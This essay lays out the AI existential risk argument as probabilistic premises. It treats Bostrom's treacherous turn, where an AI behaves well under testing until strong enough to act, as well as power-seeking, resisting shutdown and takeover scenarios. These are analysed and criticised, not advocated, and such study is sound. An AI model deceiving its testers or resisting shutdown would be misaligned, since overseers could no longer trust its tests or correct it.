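# The premises of the AI existential risk argument and how their probabilities combine

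## What does it mean to break the AI risk argument into premises?

The AI existential risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) finds the usual case for this concern inadequate, but notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that AI pioneers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have voiced it.

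Companies are building AI systems that plan and carry out longer and longer tasks. They train these systems instead of writing the aims in by hand, and they cannot yet make sure that a system ends up with the aims they wanted. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any aim. The worry is therefore that a capable enough system with the wrong aims might take power from people, who might never get it back.

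Someone could deny any one of those claims and accept the rest, so writers on the subject often set out the argument as a numbered list. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists five claims, though the last (that work on the problem is neglected and tractable) concerns how to respond to the danger, not whether it is real. Other writers give each claim a probability and multiply the probabilities. A decomposition here means breaking an overall claim into premises, usually with a probability for each.

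### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by permanent loss of control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Existential Risks*, covering any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is the wrong thing to count. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so the concern is with early extinction. And a worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell, or a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuilt, could be about as bad without killing everyone. The choice of definition affects the probability, because someone who counts permanent disempowerment as well as early extinction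 must arrive at a probability at least as high as someone with the same beliefs who counts only early extinction.

Misaligned power-seeking occurs when problems with an AI system's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with ordinary technological failure. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

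Two ideas from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) help explain why a machine might behave like this. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any goal.

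Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Carlsmith argues that its speed matters because a fast takeoff leaves people less time to learn from small failures and correct for them.

### Credences and the chain rule

The probabilities in these arguments are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, expressed as probabilities. For example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The probabilities are not frequencies, because there is no record of how often advanced AI has ended a civilisation. "P(doom)" is the popular name for a credence in an AI catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, there is no standard method for calculating it.

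People can hold different credences, but each person's credences must be non-negative and sum to one across all the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bettor who breaks the second rule by having a credence of 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false. This bettor should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor loses $5 whatever happens. A 12% credence in catastrophe and a 95% credence in survival break the same rule, although people asked about the two on different days may well give those answers.

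A conditional probability is the probability of a claim given that certain other claims are true. To find the probability of B given A, one considers only the possible futures in which A is true and works out what fraction of their total probability belongs to those in which B is also true. For example, the chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace is 4/52. If it is, the chance that the next card is also an ace is 3/51, because three aces remain among 51 cards. The chance of two aces in a row is therefore 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221.

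Extending that step to a third claim gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact, and it works whether or not the claims influence one another. Here is a toy version of the AI argument, with invented numbers:

- A: by some date, developers build AI systems capable of overpowering humanity. Probability 0.8.
- B: some of these systems seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Probability given A, 0.5.
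- C: by the same date, AI causes an existential catastrophe. Probability given A and B, 0.3.

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, a 12% chance that all three are true.

It is easy to forget that each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises. B cannot happen without A, so the probability of B without assuming A is only 0.4. Multiplying 0.8 by that 0.4 would count the uncertainty about A twice, giving 0.32 for the first two premises instead of the correct 0.4. Thorstad, restating Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument, deliberately drops "given the earlier premises" from each line. That does no harm when criticising premises one at a time, but credences in the shortened lines can't simply be multiplied.

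### "And" for catastrophe, "or" for survival

An outcome is conjunctive if it happens only when all of several conditions hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. It is disjunctive if it happens when any one of them holds, so it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each from the debate about AI. Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring several conditions together, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models it as something that any of several conditions could cause.

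But the same list of premises can be conjunctive for one outcome and disjunctive for its opposite. De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, is that denying an "and" amounts to asserting an "or" of denials:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

If catastrophe needs A, B and C, the failure of any one of them prevents it. With the toy numbers, we can find the probability that at least one fails by adding the probabilities that each is the first to fail. A fails with probability 0.2. A holds and B fails with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A and B hold and C fails with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. These add up to 0.88, which is 1 minus the 0.12 probability that all three hold.

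In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use the law to turn two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, into a list of ways in which humanity survives. In two of the four stories they examine, the first premise fails, either because science hits a barrier or because humanity bans the research. Carlsmith rewrote his own premises as ways things could turn out fine, to guard against framing effects, though he doubted that this did much for someone already used to thinking in terms of the original list.

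The worry about framing is reasonable. Readers shown a list of things that must all go wrong tend to find catastrophe far-fetched, but the same readers tend to find survival far-fetched when shown a list of things that must all go right (companies must solve the technical problem, governments must cooperate, nobody must cheat). De Morgan's law does not favour either list. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a forum post, goes further and calls the contrast between conjunctive and disjunctive framings mostly unhelpful, since any event can be written with as many "ands" and "ors" as one likes, and arguing over the label distracts from the probabilities.

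Many models mix the two in any case. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), doom has two routes. Both need transformative AI to arrive (probability p₁) and then to take over (p₂). After that, either the AI is misaligned (p₃), or it is aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it (p₄). The formula is

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

with "and" inside each route and "or" between them. The (1 − p₃) keeps a misaligned AI from counting in both. With one half in every place, purely as an illustration, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%.

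### Why the product is a lower bound

The 88% in the toy example is the probability that at least one premise fails. It is the probability of survival only if catastrophe really does need all three premises, and it may not. Nothing in the list rules out a future in which A or B is false and AI causes a catastrophe anyway. To allow for such futures, one needs an identity:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with all premises true) + P(catastrophe with some premise false)

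This holds for any list of premises, because in every possible future either all of them are true or at least one is false. If the last premise is the catastrophe itself, as C is here, then "all premises true" already includes the catastrophe, so the first term is the product from the chain rule. The second term cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. The probability is higher than the product if there is any omitted route, meaning a way the catastrophe can happen even though one of the listed premises is false.

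The toy argument omits two routes that are easy to imagine. The powerful systems might do exactly what their owners want, and the owners might use them to set up a permanent dictatorship. Or AI too weak to overpower humanity might help someone start a pandemic from which civilisation never recovers. Adding invented probabilities for these routes gives the full sum.

| Case | Probability of the case | Catastrophe, given the case | Contribution |
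|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| A true, B false | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| A false | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.142 |

In this example, the probability of catastrophe is 14.2%, and multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 12%. The gap is small, but it would be large if catastrophe were likely by routes outside the list, and we can't tell from the product whether it is.

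Carlsmith grants that his own estimate is a lower bound in this sense. It leaves out, for example, cases where someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that one of his premises requires. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the identity by splitting existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale disaster and those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control with no single dramatic event. They insist that anyone who drops the term for the second group must openly assume that it is zero.

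The product is a reliable lower bound on the probability of catastrophe only if the list of premises extends to the catastrophe itself. A and B together have a probability of 0.4, far above the 0.142 for catastrophe. The word "catastrophe" must also cover the same events, by the same date, throughout. Finally, the bound applies only to the person whose credences went into it. If 0.5 is much too high for B, then 12% may be well above any sensible estimate of the risk.

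Listing ways to survive instead gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose somebody lists several developments, each of which would guarantee survival, and multiplies the probabilities that each one fails to happen given that the earlier ones on the list also failed. A catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so its probability can't be higher than the product. Any way of surviving that is missing from the list makes the product too high.

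### Why people decompose the argument

Carlsmith gives numbers on the grounds that a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard to disagree productively. Splitting the total into premises shows where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the probability of the toy catastrophe at 12% and another puts it at 1%. If they agree on A and B but the first puts C at 0.3 and the second at 0.025, they know to discuss whether people could contain a power-seeking AI. Writing the steps down can expose hidden ones. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, one that power would help many agents reach their goals and another that many agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help with plenty of Thorstad's own goals without making a bank robbery likely. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that evidence for one step is not automatically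 evidence for the whole path. The premises can also be used to check a gut estimate. Someone who feels that the risk is about 50%, but whose premises multiply to 12%, has either left out some large routes to catastrophe or misjudged at least one number.

The method can also mislead. Carlsmith himself lists the main hazards. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that a longer list produces a lower overall probability regardless of the facts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that a very short list, or a single direct guess, can hide steps that all have to happen.

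## What premises did the original superintelligence argument rest on?

The people who first made the argument did not assign probabilities to its steps, and mostly did not number them. Alan Turing, quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Later writers tried to explain why machines would so far surpass people, and why people would then lose control.

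### Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, worked on the first of these questions. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good's reasoning has three steps:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought this more probable than not within the twentieth century.
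2. The machine can design better machines than people can. This is true by definition, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The better machines design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought this unquestionable.

The explosion does not follow from the definition, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made the missing condition explicit:

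rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the system does all the work on itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, then I cancels out and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. If recalcitrance falls as I rises, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as its developers do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times more capable.

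Good did not conclude that the explosion would be a disaster. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to a book extract in Gizmodo, people who quote the paper usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility. Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile.

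In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argues that AI could cause harm without malice. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, since it can't play chess while off. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so whether harm follows depends on the designers.

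Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter written for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that designers may wrongly think they have made an AI friendly. Human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so nobody can predict what an AI will do by imagining being in its place. Few people would knowingly destroy the world, but researchers who had built a working AI without understanding it deeply might do so by mistake, confident that it was friendly. Yudkowsky calls this an obvious path to catastrophe but does not estimate how likely it is. He notes that AI, unlike asteroid strikes, has no actuarial statistics, and takes this as a reason to worry more.

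### Bostrom's argument, step by step

*Superintelligence* brought these ideas together. Bostrom names three main premises in the chapter on doom (first-mover advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence), but the full argument also needs steps from other chapters. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

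| Step | Bostrom's wording | Offered as |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reach human-level general intelligence | "somewhat likely" this century | Likely |
| They go far beyond it, quickly | takeoff "will likely be explosive" | Likely |
| The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage | it "might well" | Likely after a fast or moderate takeoff, much less so after a slow one |
| High intelligence can go with inhumane goals | "could in principle" | Close to certain, but only as a claim about what is possible |
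| This system's goals are in fact inhumane | "could easily" | Possible |
| It has reason to seek unlimited resources and remove threats | "would likely" | Likely |
| Its good behaviour in tests misleads its developers | a treacherous turn "can result" | Possible in general, expected of a clever enough system with bad goals |
| Humanity goes extinct | "could easily" | Possible |

Bostrom did not assign his own probabilities to these steps or multiply any together. In the preface, he says that he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately, and he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He reports surveys of experts, whose combined median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought these answers gave too little probability to later dates.

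It is hard to derive a probability from Bostrom's wording. He summarizes the core of the argument by writing that the first superintelligence *may* shape the future of life, *could easily* have goals unlike ours, and *would likely* have reasons to acquire resources without limit. Readers could reasonably assign these three claims, each conditional on the ones before, probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which multiply to about 8%, or 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to about 50%. Neither figure includes the probability that anyone builds a superintelligence at all.

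Claims of bare possibility are even less useful, because several things can each be possible without being possible together. The top card of a shuffled pack could be an ace or a king, but not both. John Danaher's reconstruction of the argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) has a related problem. He put the argument into numbered steps because Bostrom had not, and the steps lead to the conclusion that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that cause human extinction. He treats this as essentially the same as saying that it could pose a significant existential risk. But something possible can still have a negligible probability, so the word "significant" needs separate support.

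### How the argument gets from "possible" to "probable"

The argument's biggest leap is about goals. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if every superintelligence anyone builds is benevolent. In Yudkowsky's own comparison with civil engineering, engineers don't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry a 30-ton vehicle, because they only have to design one bridge that will. Many possible bridges would collapse, but that tells us very little about the bridges we drive over.

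The argument also needs the premise that developers will probably fail to give a superintelligence humane goals. Bostrom supports it partly by pointing out that a goal like calculating the digits of pi is much easier to install than a goal like human flourishing, so a developer in a hurry might choose the easier one. He also argues that developers who try to install a humane goal may specify it badly. Given the goal "make us smile", a superintelligence might paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles. If its programmers forbade it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

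These examples show that sensible-sounding goals can fail, but not how often they do. Bostrom claims that it is far easier to believe you have solved the problem than to solve it, though he doesn't claim that it is insoluble. In most of the examples, programmers write down a goal and the machine follows it literally. Developers now train their systems instead, so the argument today needs a premise about which aims training tends to produce.

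Bostrom himself points to another gap, between what a dominant superintelligence could do and what it would do. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and did not use the bomb to take over the world. Bostrom lists several things that hold people back. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators have to worry that a smaller group among them will seize power next. Conquest is also expensive and bloody. He says an AI need not have these inhibitions, and concludes that it would be more likely to seize control. But this is another claim about what is possible, and his conclusion follows only if the AI that people build is something like a single-minded maximiser, with no internal divisions and no point at which it has enough.

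The step about resources also relies heavily on this assumption. Bostrom argues that an AI that wants exactly one million paperclips would not stop after making them. It could never be perfectly sure that it had counted correctly, so it could always raise its chance of success slightly by counting again or by building more computers to look for mistakes. This is right for a system that maximises its chance of success and has nothing else to spend its effort on. For a system that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success, Bostrom claims only that the plan it finds is not guaranteed to be modest.

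He also grants that an AI might not find it worthwhile to keep gathering resources if it had no easy way to expand or faced equally powerful rivals. The "would likely" in this step therefore assumes the decisive strategic advantage from earlier in the argument. That is valid in a chain of conditional probabilities, but anyone who drops the assumption has to estimate this step's probability again.

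### What the treacherous turn adds

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well would not show that it was safe, because an unfriendly AI that wanted to be let out would behave as well as a friendly one. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had already warned in 2010, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that an unsafe AI might mimic benevolence until it became powerful.

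In some versions, the AI isn't pretending during testing, so early tests couldn't catch it lying. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a credence on new evidence, shows what this step can and can't do. Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a system is dangerous, and suppose that safe systems always pass the tests. If dangerous systems always pass too, a pass leaves the credence at 0.5. If only 40% of dangerous systems would pass, a pass lowers it to

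(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The possibility of a treacherous turn, in which a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to act, can remove the reassurance that passing a safety test would otherwise give. It can't raise the probability that the system is dangerous above what it was before the test, so the reasons to think the system is dangerous have to come from the argument's steps about goals.

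Danaher worries that if no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence against a treacherous turn, we can't even rule out that a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding. He suspects that Bostrom, as a good Bayesian, would heavily discount the danger after enough reassuring evidence, but he finds no such qualification in the chapter. The endnotes do leave some room for one. Bostrom writes there that an AI is briefly vulnerable when it first realises that it should hide its intentions, because it has not yet hidden that realisation. He also allows that bad behaviour during development is a clear warning sign, even though good behaviour proves little. If some dangerous systems would give themselves away like this, good behaviour is some evidence of safety, and how strong it is depends on what fraction of them would.

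### Which steps the argument could do without

Some of the steps matter only because they support others. On Bostrom's account, for instance, a machine mainly needs to be good at improving AI to take off, since it could then develop whatever other skills it lacked.

The speed of takeoff matters mostly because a faster takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, though Bostrom shows that a fast takeoff isn't necessary for one. In his example, going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, and the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. Nine months into its takeoff, the leader's system begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three months later it is a strong superintelligence. The rival is then only six months into its own takeoff, three months short of the point where its system would start to accelerate. The argument doesn't need a decisive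 strategic advantage either if many AI systems could together push humanity aside. Ben Garfinkel and Tom Adamczewski later questioned how much the argument should rely on a sudden leap by one system.

The orthogonality thesis answers the objection that any sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise and kind. Someone with direct evidence that a particular system had terrible goals wouldn't need the thesis, because that system would show that such a combination is possible. The argument doesn't need the treacherous turn if takeoff lasts only hours, since there would be no time to act on any test, or if developers would release a system they knew to be dangerous, perhaps because a competitor was about to release one.

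Every version of the argument makes three claims: AI systems, alone or together, become able to overcome human resistance; they act on aims that leave humanity dead or permanently without control; and nobody stops them in time. Bostrom says least about the third in setting out the core argument, although he admits that it might seem "incredible" for a project to release such a system, or for the rest of society to let it. He responds with a scenario in which self-driving cars and military robots have accidents at first, then fewer as they get smarter, until everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. People who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong, and whole industries depend on AI development continuing. When a much more general system passes its tests, its makers see no reason to hold back. The scenario plausibly explains how careful people could release a dangerous system,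 but Bostrom does not estimate how likely they would be to do so.

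## What do philosophers find when they write the argument out formally?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Bostrom's argument is hard to test for validity because its claims about what "could", "might well" and "would likely" happen don't connect step by step. Other philosophers, some writing before him, have set out the argument or parts of it as short lists of premises. If one of these versions is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its premises.

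### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed Good's intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

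1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument is valid because each line establishes the condition for the next. But it covers only whether superintelligence will arrive, and Chalmers does not try to settle whether that would be good or bad.

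Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or an AI+ that sees no advantage in building a successor. Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion almost empty. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue. Someone who is certain of all three premises but sees a 30% chance of a defeater is committed only to a probability of at least 70% for superintelligence.

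Premise 2 depends on developers reaching AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that premise 2 requires only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it.

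Premise 3 needs much more support. Chalmers defends it with a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

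Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, compared with the average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad adds that the example concerns design ability, whereas the thesis is about intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

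Thorstad gives several reasons to expect diminishing returns:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and labour into the work.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work as much as they like, the algorithm still can't run more than ten times as fast.
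- Rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model of world population, based on accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026.

These are good reasons not to treat premise 3 as near certain. Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, because exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already pointed out that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail when that measure is rescaled.

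Critics of the intelligence explosion may also be attacking a stronger claim than the risk argument requires. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

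Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the whole case to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1, they take it to mean general intelligence, the human kind extended to virtually every domain. In premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid because it commits the fallacy of equivocation.

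Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a system that exceeds people at almost everything should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt premise 1 instead. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to notice that seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could notice this could not also notice that some things matter more than winning at chess.

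Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider whether its goal was worth having, but that doesn't mean it would give the goal up. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it does.

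Häggström admits that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but thinks it would be imprudent to give it a probability of zero.

Häggström's point about this uncertainty applies to every premise in the debate. Doubt about a premise lowers the risk, but only certainty that the premise is false, and that there is no other route to catastrophe, would bring it to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a credence of 0.3 in the Tall Order and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is false. Even if the truth of the Tall Order would remove the danger completely, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. It might not, because the true morality could favour replacing people with beings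 capable of more happiness. Häggström adds that he does not mean a tiny risk, and his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

The equivocation is also easier to repair than Müller and Cannon suggest. The argument can be stated without the word "intelligence", because it needs only the claim that a system able to overpower people might not be moved by moral reflection to spare them. Many people understand ethics and behave badly anyway, so the ability to reflect does not guarantee good goals. Chalmers had already shown that the intelligence explosion argument can work without a single measure of intelligence. He replaces it with one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as waging war, and adds the premise that enough of the first brings more of the second.

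*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a different error, the move from "possible" to "probable", which also affects Bostrom's argument. Defining intelligence differently would not fix this error.

### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

A survey by Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), which Thorstad cites, is the source for treating the singularity hypothesis and power-seeking as the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. Thorstad also points to a power-seeking argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which replaces "could" with "will" at every step:

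1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it will not try to do what its designers want.
4. If someone builds such misaligned AI, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries to disempower humanity, it will succeed.
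6. So AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

This argument is also valid, and readers can put their own probabilities on the premises. Those for premises 1 and 5 depend on what "capable" means. Here, an AI is capable only if it would succeed if it tried. Premise 5 is then true by definition, and the possibility that people (or well-behaved AI systems) could successfully resist is a reason to doubt premise 1. A reader who takes "capable" to mean "has a fair chance" will find premise 1 easier to accept, but should then be less sure of premise 5. Using the loose meaning in premise 1 and the strict one in premise 5 would be the kind of equivocation that Müller and Cannon describe.

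The word "permanently" also matters, because not every loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales observes that even if AI might seize vast power, it does not follow that humanity would be disempowered. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, several of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

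Premise 4 is the most contested step because it relies on instrumental convergence, which the 2024 survey defines only as a claim about which subgoals are *useful*. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, under which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

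Misalignment alone does not close this gap. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it might be harmless. Thorstad doubts that training will produce misalignment as drastic as the argument needs, because language models already understand a lot about human morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that models will not misread instructions as crudely as older examples suggest. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do, since a dangerous system that understood the question would give the same answer.

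Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns agents that choose the best available policy for some set of rewards. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in whichever of two states it prefers. It cares only about where it ends up. Any three different values can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under two-thirds of the assignments, because staying on leaves it more options.

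Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the options. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with four harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep, and calls these states Dreamland. Four of the six outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the agent retires there for two-thirds of the assignments. If real agents would behave like that, designers could easily fix the danger. If they would instead see Dreamland as just another way of being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

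The theorem also gives every way of shuffling the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose and train systems for particular purposes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls this equal weighting designer neutrality. The paper also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which models treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. Because of these objections, nobody can derive a probability for premise 4 from the theorems. The objections don't show that the probability is low, because it depends on the goals that training produces.

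### What does validity guarantee when the premises are uncertain?

Validity guarantees a true conclusion only when all the premises are true, and nobody is certain of all the premises in these arguments. When premises are uncertain, a theorem named after the philosopher Ernest Adams limits how improbable the conclusion can be. A claim's improbability is 1 minus its probability, and the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises.

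If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the probability that the conclusion is false can't be more than the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

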